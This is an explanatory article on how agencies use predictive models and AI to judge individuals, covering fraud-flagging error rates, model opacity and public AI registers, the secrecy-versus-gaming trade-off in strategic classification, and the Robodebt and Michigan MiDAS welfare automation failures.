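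Other follow-ups from 2026 are less encouraging about digital twins. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model given personal information matched about 53% of a Dutch panel's answers, compared with 48% without any. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which individuals differed from the average, and that newer models didn't reliably fix this.

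Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and the models often placed people with extreme traits near the middle. The study used older models, such as GPT-4, so current ones may do better. Still, an institution that links a pseudonymous account to a name can read everything the owner wrote there and may still judge the owner's character poorly.

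### Thirteen caught and 88 wrongly flagged

Errors matter more when an agency is looking for something rare. The best register model in the Dutch contest found 64% of the people who had a child and correctly ruled out 91% of those who didn't. Suppose an agency used a fraud model with the same rates on 1,000 claimants, 20 of whom were committing fraud. The model would flag about 13 of those 20, along with about 88 innocent claimants. This is only an illustration, since real fraud models have their own error rates.

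| Per 1,000 people | Births (150 have a child) | Fraud (20 commit it) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 96 | 13 |
| Missed | 54 | 7 |
| Wrongly flagged | 77 | 88 |
| Correctly cleared | 773 | 892 |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 13% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but in the fraud column it wrongly flags 9% of 980 honest people, which is 88. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, it would have to clear about 98.7% of honest claimants. The Dutch survey model came fairly close, clearing 98% of the people who had no child, but largely because people had told the researchers their plans. Claimants who intend to commit fraud are unlikely to tell a benefits agency.

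Every fact the agency holds about those 88 people may be correct, including their rent, their wages and who lives with them, and the agency may still treat them as probable cheats. A more complete file would expose them further and might not clear them. An institution can get much better at observing people while its model of each person stays poor, and still act on that model.

Predictions are also less accurate for some people than for others. Jia and colleagues found that their simulations were least accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, although Park and colleagues found no such gap beyond what people's own consistency would explain. Trying a different model may not help. In the Dutch registers, the five best models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

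### Better than the alternative?

Agencies can't check everyone, so it may be fairer to compare the model with how they would otherwise choose whom to check. In the fraud example, the model flags 101 people, 13 of whom committed fraud, while checking 101 people at random would find about two. The real Dutch figures show a similar advantage, since 55% of the people the register model picked had a child, against 15% of people overall.

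Whether that accuracy justifies using the model depends on what happens to the people it flags. Making 88 unnecessary two-minute phone calls may be reasonable if it means finding 11 more frauds than chance would. But if the agency stops payments to everyone flagged until they prove their innocence, 88 honest people may be unable to pay the rent.

Modestly accurate predictions might also be better than human judgement. These studies didn't test this, because none of them had caseworkers make the same predictions, but older research mostly favours formulas. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules usually did at least as well as trained clinicians, and later reviews largely agreed. But caseworkers can ask the person a question, and the Dutch survey shows that a single honest answer can be very useful.

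Meehl's argument also supports simple rules better than complicated ones. If one feature predicts an outcome almost as well as the best of 15,160 models, an agency gives up little accuracy by using a rule that claimants can read. But in the Dutch registers, the best model scored three times as high as a short demographic formula (0.59 versus 0.19), so an agency there would lose a lot of accuracy by using the formula. Cantrell and colleagues advise policymakers to measure how much a complex model improves on a simple rule instead of assuming that it does.

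How accurately institutions can predict people, and how much more data helps, will vary by outcome. Things that change slowly, such as height or household income, are easier to predict than things that depend on a single decision. In the American data, outcomes about parents had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers. Measures that combined several questions, such as a scale of material hardship, were somewhat more predictable than single answers, probably because random variation in the answers averages out.

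Groups are even easier to predict, for much the same reason. An insurer can set a premium if it knows roughly how many customers will claim, even if it doesn't know which ones. The same could be true of persuasion. Across five experiments, Park and colleagues' best twins overstated the typical effect about fivefold, but the simulated effect sizes closely tracked the real ones. An agency choosing between two letters to people in debt might be able to use such simulations to pick the more effective letter, even if it can't predict which people will pay.

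## Why can an institution become harder to understand when it uses AI?

When a model wrongly flags someone, that person may be unable to find out why, for several reasons that people often lump together as the "black box" problem. An agency could remove some of these reasons by publishing a document or answering the phone. Others come from the kind of model it chose, and at least one would remain even if the agency disclosed everything it knew.

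### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its decisions. The organisation may keep the workings secret, people may lack the training to understand them, or the model may be so complex that even its programmers can't follow it. For example, a neural network can combine thousands of inputs in ways that don't correspond to any reason a person would give.

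The remedy depends on why the system is hard to understand. An agency can end secrecy by publishing details of the system, though it may not want to. The British government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets agencies withhold details that could harm law enforcement or a firm's commercial interests, or help people game the system. Publishing code does little for a claimant who can't read it and needs a plain explanation or an adviser. Publishing also can't provide an explanation that the engineers themselves don't have.

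Complexity is still partly a choice, because someone decides which kind of model to use. The tests on American families showed that a simple rule people can read is sometimes almost as accurate as a complex model.

In *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), the philosopher Vincent Müller classifies opacity by who can't see the reason for a decision. In "shallow" opacity, only the person being judged can't see it. For example, a bank tells a customer that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out why if it wanted to. Müller treats this as a matter of power and notes that it doesn't require AI. In "standard" or black-box opacity, the experts can't see the reason either.

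Müller's "deep" opacity concerns data more than decisions. Nobody can know everything a dataset might reveal, because someone may later combine it with other data or invent a better method of analysis. People who wrote under a pseudonym ten years ago could not have known that a language model would one day connect their posts to their names. The forum's owners could not have known either, so nobody could have given the writers the information they needed for informed consent.

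More openness can't fix this, because there is no answer to disclose. An agency can hold less identifiable data or add random noise to it. In one version Müller describes, a coin toss determines whether each person answers truthfully or at random. With enough people, a statistician can still estimate the overall rate, but no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it.

### Causes outside the model

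An agency can also become harder to understand because of how it buys, runs and staffs an AI system. An agency that buys a model may not know how it works, or may have agreed to keep the seller's secrets. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) found that outside firms built or helped build about 63% of the AI uses for which federal agencies had to report a developer in 2025. Before signing a contract, agencies could insist on the right to inspect the product and disclose information about it, but they have much less leverage afterwards.

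Retraining changes a model as new cases come in, so what people learned about it last year may no longer be true. To explain an old decision, the agency also needs the version that made it. Keeping every version can solve that part of the problem.

Individual treatment makes it harder to compare cases. Under a published points system, two neighbours can compare their letters and see that one of them has too few points. If a model weighs fifty details of each case, the neighbours will differ in many of them, and any of those differences might explain the result. Giving each neighbour their own score wouldn't help much, so the agency would have to publish results for large groups or let people test how the score changes when one detail changes.

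AI can also replace an official whom people could ask. *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (Ranchordás, 2024) argues that government has become invisible to citizens as service counters and human help disappear. A clerk at a counter might not know why a claim had stalled, but could open the file and notice a missing form. Agencies can keep such staff, but this helps only if the staff have the relevant information. DWP doesn't tell its officials which requests its fraud model picked, and Canada's visa officers are in a similar position.

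### A model its makers can read

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which tourists and visiting relatives often need. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents about this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The system is well documented on paper. The model is a decision tree, which puts each application through a series of simple tests, so anyone who can see the tree can trace how a case reached its category. It separates applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it doesn't refuse anyone. An officer still checks whether each person is admissible to Canada, makes the final decision and may reconsider eligibility.

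The National Research Council, a government research body, reviewed the model and called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". The reviewers endorsed retraining the model every three months. They suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

The department also completed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canada requires for automated decision systems. Each answer carries a weight, and the total places the system at one of four levels. The level determines which safeguards the system needs. The visa model was placed at level 2, moderate impact. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, but only nine of the 65 take a long answer.

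A department can complete this kind of form without revealing much. The assessment describes procedures for testing bias and keeping audit trails, but repeatedly notes that many of the supporting documents aren't public. It gives little detail about which facts the model uses, how it separates simple cases from complex ones, or how this sorting affects what happens next.

Officers don't learn the sorting rules or receive the model's analysis of an application. This should stop them from simply deferring to the model. It also means that an applicant who managed to reach the officer on their case couldn't learn from the officer how the model had sorted the application.

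### What applicants work out for themselves

Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters, three of which were specifically about this visa. In those three, people discussed why the department had refused them, how long they would wait, and when and how to apply.

One poster's friend needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours on the way to Japan. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stop and received a refusal letter citing insufficient assets and finances. The poster asked, "Is this not enough?" In threads like this, users compare cases to guess at a threshold they can't see. They suggest showing proof of property, getting a letter from an employer approving the leave, and avoiding any hint of wanting to stay.

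Researchers call the result a folk theory, an informal account of how a system makes decisions, pieced together by the people subject to it. Folk theories can be useful but also wrong. One poster reasoned that a normal visa should take half the official processing time because that time was an average for all applications, which doesn't follow. Another reported getting a visa after 270 days, while others in the thread put the official figure at around 400.

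Das and colleagues argue that this shared knowledge mostly helps people with common circumstances, because people with unusual cases will find few similar ones to compare. They also suggest that folk theories could backfire. If applicants start to bend the truth to fit what they think the department wants, officers will have more to verify, and later applicants will wait longer. Both effects are plausible, but the study didn't measure either.

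The study identifies three asymmetries between the official account and the applicants' experience. Das and colleagues call unequal access to the decision logic "epistemic asymmetry". Reviewers can inspect the tree, while applicants have to piece together the criteria from refusal letters and other people's stories.

"Jurisdictional asymmetry" means people deal with the same system from different national positions. The documents describe uniform rules, but applicants wonder whether their passport, the visa office or an existing US visa will affect the result. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply alone or with family, and how much money to show. The assessment mentions testing for gender bias but doesn't substantially address nationality or wealth.

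"Temporal-relational asymmetry" concerns the harm caused by waiting, which often affects families as well as applicants. The department rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" and treated refusals as reversible. But a reversal in December would come too late for one pregnant poster who wanted her parents with her for a birth in November.

This evidence has serious limits. Only about 5% of the collected posts, roughly 160, were about this visa. Reddit users aren't a representative sample of applicants, and people who got a quick approval have less reason to post. The researchers also couldn't recover deleted posts, which may have included some of the most sensitive cases.

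It is also hard to tell how much of the applicants' confusion comes from AI. The model doesn't refuse anyone, so a puzzling refusal letter comes from an officer's decision. Immigration lawyers have complained about generic refusals in connection with Chinook, a separate Excel-based tool that condenses files for officers and that the department says isn't AI. Das and colleagues didn't compare these posts with posts from before the department introduced its model. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI made the visa process harder to understand, though it is better evidence that a model its makers can interpret may still be opaque to the people it judges.

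### Are human officials any easier to understand?

Human officials are opaque too, and in some ways they are harder to investigate than algorithms. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. An employer who rejects a woman can lie about the reason, or may not know the real reason, since psychologists have found that people often make up reasons for their choices afterwards. A court can question the employer, but it can't rerun the decision with one fact about the applicant changed.

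Investigators can test an algorithm even if nobody can explain it. They can take a real application, change one detail and see whether the score changes. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this doesn't require reading the code, which wouldn't be enough anyway, because in general the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the program that builds the screener from past cases. To set up the trainer, people have to specify what it should predict, which facts it may use and which past cases it should learn from. Suppose a firm's screener ranks women lower for sales jobs. Investigators can check whether the firm trained it to predict sales or managers' opinions of past staff, which might reflect old prejudices. They can also look for cases in which staff overrode the score.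 With a human recruiter, they would have to infer all of this.

A human recruiter can be examined through sworn statements, testimony and tests for bias, but this would almost certainly cost more than examining a model, according to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a paper on American discrimination law.

Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make organisations store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it all available for examination and experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

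The Canadian visa system shows why these conditions matter. The department could rerun its decision tree on an old application with one fact changed, but the applicant can't. If the department retrains the tree every three months, testing the decision of someone who waited 400 days may require a version from four retrainings ago. Even then, the test wouldn't show how the officer weighed the evidence. If only the institution can run such tests, they help it understand its own decisions without making them clearer to outsiders.

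The philosopher Eric Schliesser argues on Crooked Timber that when a language model contributes to a failure, investigators may be unable to work out which instructions or internal states were responsible. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, but Schliesser sees no equivalent for language models. One reader replied that human experts are opaque in much the same way. Others noted that people can still probe a language model with test questions, but that its maker can change the model without warning. An investigator might then be testing a different system from the one that made the decision.

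### Are public registers complete, and who uses them?

Many governments now publish a register, a list of the AI systems they use with a description of each. A register can reveal that a model exists, but it doesn't let outsiders run it. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it. Only the American one had a field for how to appeal, only the American and Dutch ones covered risks, and only the American and French ones covered outside evaluation.

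The American register covered 21 of the 23 kinds of information in the comparison, more than any other. But on average, agencies had filled in each kind for only about 55% of the records that called for it. Argentina's register had all its entries filled in, but it covered only five kinds.

Completed forms also don't show which systems are missing. Das and Guha could match only six of the 133 records in the British register to any of the 135 British entries in a separate European database. Different names and definitions probably explain some of this, but the small overlap suggests that neither list is close to complete.

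The British government met its target of publishing records of its algorithmic tools by the end of 2025. But according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and left out the departments' associated public bodies. In Australia, the news site Region (2026) reports that many federal agencies aren't properly meeting their duty to publish statements about their use of AI.

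Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Some of the others may not use AI. But *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that officers use on visa applications. It also cites a count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. The visa model is therefore unusually well documented, since it has both a published assessment and a peer review.

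The American inventories show that a register can grow without becoming consistently more informative. They grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, and agencies left fewer required answers blank. But Das and colleagues traced individual systems through the inventories and found that what the public learns depends heavily on how an agency classifies its own system. In 2025, agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for "high-impact" systems already in use. DHS decided that ELITE, the address-finding tool used by ICE, isn't high-impact, so DHS doesn't have to answer those questions about it.

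The researchers traced 272 systems that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, 44 of them had left the top category. Agencies moved 28 of these directly to "not high-impact", which required no written justification. They gave no reason for 18 of those 28. A middle category, for systems presumed high-impact until the agency decided otherwise, required a justification, and the Justice Department used the same sentence as its justification for all 32 of its entries there.

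Agencies also left the question about potential impacts blank for 45% of the high-impact systems in use, and nearly all of those blanks came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department's 2024 entry for a score that assesses patients' care needs listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the model's inputs. In 2025, it left that answer blank. The 2025 inventory also dropped a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement.

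There is less evidence about who reads these registers. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British register, describes in *Working in the open* how it analysed records in March 2026 to judge how well they increase public understanding and trust. In the Netherlands, Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear who the city's register was for.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested one Dutch city's register with eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices. They examined the entry for Avola, software that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules and doesn't learn from data, so its complexity isn't the main obstacle. Even so, the participants helped identify hazards that the researchers couldn't have found from the register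 alone, including wrongful denials of benefits and people's inability to contest them. Eight participants can't represent the public, but they knew far more about such systems than most claimants do.

Registers can still change how agencies behave, even if few claimants read them. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research that found a "disciplinary effect" on the organisations that fill them in, because they have to take stock of their systems and consider the risks. Some auditors and researchers now suggest writing registers mainly for watchdogs and oversight bodies, which have the expertise to question an agency on other people's behalf.

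## Must the rules be kept secret to stop people gaming them?

Agencies that refuse to explain how a model works often argue that people who understood it would cheat. DWP gave this reason for withholding details of its fraud model. Wisconsin's unemployment agency refused to release manuals for its fraud-detection system because the information "could be used to avoid or thwart" its methods, according to MuckRock's *Google UI fraud data and policies*. *How a Small Legal Aid Team Took on Algorithmic Black Boxing* (Eubanks, 2022) reports that Arkansas's employment agency argued disclosure would give "bad actors" a "competitive advantage" over legitimate claimants.

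Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. A decision-maker sets a rule, and people change their features (the facts the rule uses) if the change costs less than the benefit it brings. In symbols, a person with features x picks the new features u that maximise

V × f(u) − c(x, u)

Here f(u) is 1 if the rule approves someone with features u and 0 if it doesn't, V is what approval is worth to the person, and c(x, u) is the cost of changing from x to u.

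Secrecy discourages honest changes as well as gaming, in which a person's features change but their merit doesn't. A borrower might game the rules by opening credit cards they don't need so that they seem to use less of their available credit. But a borrower who pays down debt becomes a safer customer, and a disabled claimant who sends in a missing medical letter makes the file more accurate.

### A threshold of 60 points

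Suppose an agency approves anyone with at least 60 points, and approval is worth 10 to an applicant. One applicant is entitled to approval, but their file shows only 55 points. They could document 7 more, perhaps with letters from a doctor and a landlord, by spending time and fees worth 3. If they know the threshold, they get the letters, reach 62 points and gain a net 7.

Now suppose the agency keeps the threshold secret, and the applicant believes it is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90. They think 55 points would pass with probability 5/40, or 12.5%, and 62 points with probability 12/40, or 30%. So they expect the letters to raise their chance of approval by 17.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.175 × 10 = 1.75. The letters cost 3, so the applicant doesn't get them, and the agency refuses an entitled person.

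Secrecy also deters cheats. Someone with 55 points who isn't entitled to approval, but could fake 7 more at a cost of 3, would do the same sums and give up too. If secrecy deters 100 people and 70 of them are entitled, it prevents 30 wrong approvals and causes 70 wrong refusals. If only 30 are entitled, it prevents 70 wrong approvals and causes 30 wrong refusals. An agency that considers both mistakes equally bad should prefer secrecy only if most of the people it deters are cheats. If the agency thinks a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong approval, it should prefer secrecy only if the cheats deterred outnumber the entitled people deterred by more than three to one.

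Faking evidence may also cost less than gathering it honestly. In this example, secrecy deters people for whom the extra points cost between 1.75 and 10. That includes an honest applicant who must spend 3 to get the letters, but not a cheat who can forge them for 1. A fraudster who submits many applications can also work out the threshold from the results, but most honest people apply only once.

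### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, model people who have to guess the rule. Applicants see how the rule treated some other people, form a guess g about the real rule f, and change their features to satisfy g. The institution then judges them by f. If err(f, g) is the share of people the institution judges wrongly in this situation, then

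price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

The second term is the institution's error rate when everyone knows the rule. A positive price means secrecy makes the institution's own decisions less accurate.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy changes the result only for applicants who would have passed if they had known the rule. The price of opacity is therefore the share of applicants who deserve approval but fail because of secrecy, minus the share who don't deserve approval and fail because of secrecy. This is the same comparison as in the example of the 100 applicants.

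Secrecy must raise the error rate if it changes the results of more than twice as many people as the open rule misjudges. Suppose the open rule misjudges 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the results of 12%. Any undeserving people in that 12% were wrongly approved under the open rule, so they make up at most 5% of applicants. The remaining 7% or more are deserving people whom the institution now refuses, so the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

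Even good guesses can lead to many mistakes, because people do only as much as they think they need to. Suppose the threshold is 60 and everyone can add up to 7 points, so anyone who starts with at least 53 can pass. If they all believe the threshold is 59, everyone who starts with 53 to 59 points stops at 59 and fails. If they all believe it is 61, only those who start with 53 fail, of those who could pass, because they think the threshold is out of reach.

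Ghalme and colleagues tested the model with 20,222 loan records from the peer-to-peer lending site Prosper and simulated how applicants would respond. When applicants knew the rule, it was about 84% accurate. When the rule was hidden and each applicant could see only a few other people's results, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points. It fell by about 4 points even when each could see 4,096 results. But the researchers treated Prosper's own risk scores as the truth about who deserved a loan, and no real borrowers responded to the rule. The test shows that secrecy could make a rule substantially less accurate, but not that this has happened to any real lender.

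The result also depends on which rule the lender uses. Ghalme and colleagues used one designed for applicants who know it. A lender that expects gaming sets a higher bar, so even creditworthy people have to make an effort to pass, and if the rule is secret, many of them don't know how. A lender could choose a rule to suit applicants' guesses if it could predict them all, but secrecy usually makes applicants' behavior harder to predict. Still, secrecy does improve accuracy in some cases.

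Secrecy can also lead people to respond to an old rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model this in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* People in their model can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students do when they rely on last year's admission cutoffs. In the worst case, the decision-maker's mistakes can multiply by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people give more weight to older rules. With γ at 0.9, that means ten times as many mistakes. The worst-case multiple could be even larger where many different kinds of applicant can make themselves look the same. This is a reason to be cautious about retraining a secret model often.

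An institution could also disclose part of the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study an institution that announces several possible rules and privately chooses one. Their applicants are cautious and make a change only if it would satisfy every rule on the list. If the agency in the example announced that its threshold was between 58 and 62, the applicant who could reach 62 would still get the letters, but someone who could reach only 60 would not, even though 60 meets the actual threshold.

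In one simulation, accuracy rose from 88.4% with a fully public rule to 99.2% with three possible rules. Hikri and Rosenfeld designed the data to show that such a gain was possible, so the simulation is little evidence of how often one would occur. They also prove that announcing a range of thresholds, instead of several different rules, can't raise the best accuracy an institution could achieve, though it can discourage people from changing their features. Whether that helps again depends on how many of those people are qualified.

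### People with fewer people to ask

When institutions keep their rules secret, people guess at them from the cases they hear about, and some people hear about more cases than others. Ghalme and colleagues used the social network among Prosper's users to simulate what each would learn from their contacts. One user would have got a loan if she had left her application alone, but lenders had turned down all but one of her contacts, so she guessed wrongly, changed her application and failed. Another user could have passed with reasonable effort but had too few contacts to learn this, so she didn't try.

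*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) studies this inequality between groups. Members of each group infer the rule from their peers' results, so they can learn only about features that vary among those peers. If nobody you know owns a home, you can't tell from their results how much owning one matters.

Bechavod and colleagues model honest improvement, with a decision-maker who is trying to help and chooses the rule that produces the largest total improvement across all groups. Even so, one group's true quality can decline, because the best rule overall may steer that group towards the wrong changes. They also find conditions under which every group improves, for example when the groups face similar costs. So unequal knowledge doesn't always hurt the less informed group, but it can do so even when the decision-maker means well.

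More disclosure doesn't always narrow the gap between groups either. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) compares a group that can change its features easily with one that can't. If people allow for uncertainty in what the institution tells them, the gap is often smallest when the institution reveals only part of the rule. Full disclosure can help the advantaged group more, because that group can act on the information more easily. If people instead take a vague hint at face value, the advantaged group may lose more, because it puts more effort into useless changes.

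### What happened when people learned the rule

Colombia provides the best real-world evidence for secrecy. In the 1990s it began giving poor families a score from 0 to 100, based on household interviews, and urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave the formula to municipal officials. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the scores of about 18 million people and found that from 1998 an unusually large number fell just below the cutoff. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation cost the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

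But much of the cheating seems to have come from officials, not claimants. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom scored below the cutoff. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. They came from different neighbourhoods but had the same survey supervisor and data entry worker. The bunching below the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which fits with politicians buying votes. It also appeared to be smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers. So the case supports limiting what officials know, but also suggests that public scrutiny can reduce cheating.

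Colombia's government introduced a new scoring algorithm in 2016 and refused to make it public, according to *Chosen by a Secret Algorithm*, by CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. The government argued that if it disclosed the algorithm, people would cheat so much that it would cause a macroeconomic crisis. Fundación Karisma (2025), a Colombian digital rights group, reports that the algorithm was still confidential in August 2025.

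Björkegren and colleagues tested the effects of disclosure in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Some learned how the model worked. With standard models, disclosure reduced predictive performance by an average of 23%.

The changes people made in Kenya were all gaming, which helps explain the apparent conflict with Ghalme and colleagues. Sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income, and participants who really were high earners had no missing documents to supply. Secrecy had no honest changes to discourage, so the experiment shows it in the most favorable light. Many benefit claims are different, because entitled people often fail for lack of evidence.

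### Losing the advantage of private information

Better information gives an institution another kind of advantage, even when nobody is cheating. Suppose a shop has two customers for a product that costs nothing to supply, and one would pay up to 100 while the other would pay up to 60. If the shop can't tell them apart, its best single price is 60, which brings in 120, and the first customer pays 40 less than they were willing to. If the shop can predict what each would pay, it charges 100 and 60, and that 40 goes to the shop.

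The first customer benefited because the shop didn't know how much they would pay. Economists call this an information rent. Workers have one too when an employer doesn't know the lowest wage they would accept. A customer who knew which facts set the price could try to look like someone who would pay less. The shop might call that gaming, but it is much like keeping a straight face while haggling. Keeping the pricing rule secret makes it harder for customers to do this.

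Price discrimination can also help poorer customers. If one customer would pay 100 and another only 40, a shop with a single price would charge 100 and sell only to the first. A shop that could tell them apart would sell to both. Since institutions often predict individuals poorly, a real shop would misjudge some customers and lose sales.

### When secrecy makes sense

The case for secrecy is strongest when a signal is easy to fake, few honest people need to change it, and the secret is likely to hold. The last condition is often hard to meet. In a study that Björkegren and colleagues cite, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. They didn't need to know the formula to guess from the question that owning a television might count against them.

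The case for secrecy also depends on what the agency is hiding. Colombia's secret formula affects who qualifies for help, so people who don't know it may not know what evidence to provide. DWP's model selects which requests staff will check, and an honest person it flags can still get the money, usually after a short delay. Secrecy is easier to defend in DWP's case, though it still makes unfair patterns harder to detect.

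An agency can also explain a system without publishing all of it. Colombia's constitutional court, the Corte Constitucional (2025), called algorithmic transparency a fundamental guarantee in a democratic society but acknowledged that publishing source code can cause problems. A later government directive, summarised by the law firm Cuatrecasas, requires public bodies asked about source code to provide either the code or an explanation of it.

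Another option is to rely on features that are hard to fake. In Kenya, people found it easier to change how many texts they sent than how many they received, and easier to change their average call length than how much it varied. Björkegren and colleagues built a model that gave less weight to behaviour people could easily change. Disclosing the model reduced its performance by about 8%, compared with 23% for the standard models. But a feature that is hard to fake may also be hard for an honest person to improve or document.

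Random checks can deter cheats without hiding the rule from anyone. In the example of the 60-point threshold, a cheat who knows the rule gains 7 by faking the evidence. Suppose the agency verifies a randomly chosen share q of applications, always detects a fake, and both refuses the cheat and fines them 25. The cheat's expected gain is then

10(1 − q) − 25q − 3 = 7 − 35q

This is negative if the agency checks more than 20% of applications. The entitled applicant can still get the letters and pass, but will occasionally have to show that they are real. With a smaller fine, the agency would have to check more people, and with no fine it would have to check more than 70%. Random checks are therefore more practical when the agency can verify evidence cheaply and doesn't hold up payments while it does so.

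## What happened when welfare agencies automated their decisions?

Random checks work only if an agency looks at the evidence before it acts. Several welfare agencies skipped that step. When two databases disagreed about someone's income, the agencies treated this as proof that the person owed money and left it to the person to show otherwise.

### An average in place of a payslip

Australia's case is the most fully documented. From 2015 to 2019, its Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as "Robodebt", to recover overpaid benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

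The department could see the fortnightly earnings that claimants had reported and the annual pay that employers had reported to the tax office. Unemployment benefit depended on income in each fortnight, which an annual total doesn't reveal. Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch usually sought payslips from the claimant or the employer. Under Robodebt, if the claimant didn't supply the details, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment in the tax record, which was often the whole year.

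Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and claim benefit for the second half with no income. That person earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Averaging over the year gives 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefit.

Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150. (The real formula had more steps.) An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425, so the software calculates a debt of

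13 × A$425 = A$5,525

The person owes nothing. If someone else hid their job and claimed the full benefit during the 13 fortnights when they were working, they would owe 13 × A$550 = A$7,150. Averaging would still produce a bill of A$5,525, the same as the honest claimant's.

Averaging works if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim unemployment benefit because their earnings have just changed.

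Claimants could see very little of this. In its early letters, the department asked people to confirm their annual income online, without making clear that it might average the figure. Many did, because the total was correct. The letters also left out the phone number of the team that handled the reviews. People might need payslips from five or six years earlier to disprove a debt.

Some officials had known about the problem from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging in this way didn't fit the law. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants couldn't find them.

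Madeleine Masterton took the question to the Federal Court in early 2019. The department then reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. The government conceded the point in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. Until then, a person who fought hard enough could get their own debt cancelled, but the department kept sending the same kind of demand to other people.

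The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million under that settlement. After the royal commission published evidence of what officials had known, the claimants sought more, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission calculated that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved, not counting the second settlement. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts.

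### Fraud by unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused claimants of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $47 million, went live in October 2013 and compared what claimants had reported with what employers had reported. According to the claimants who later sued, it also spread a quarter's pay evenly over the weeks in that quarter, much as Robodebt did with a year's pay.

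When the figures didn't match, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking once their benefit ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, or picked certain answers, the system recorded fraud. The claimant then owed the supposed overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a $3,000 discrepancy became a $15,000 debt before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the fraud finding when it took their refund.

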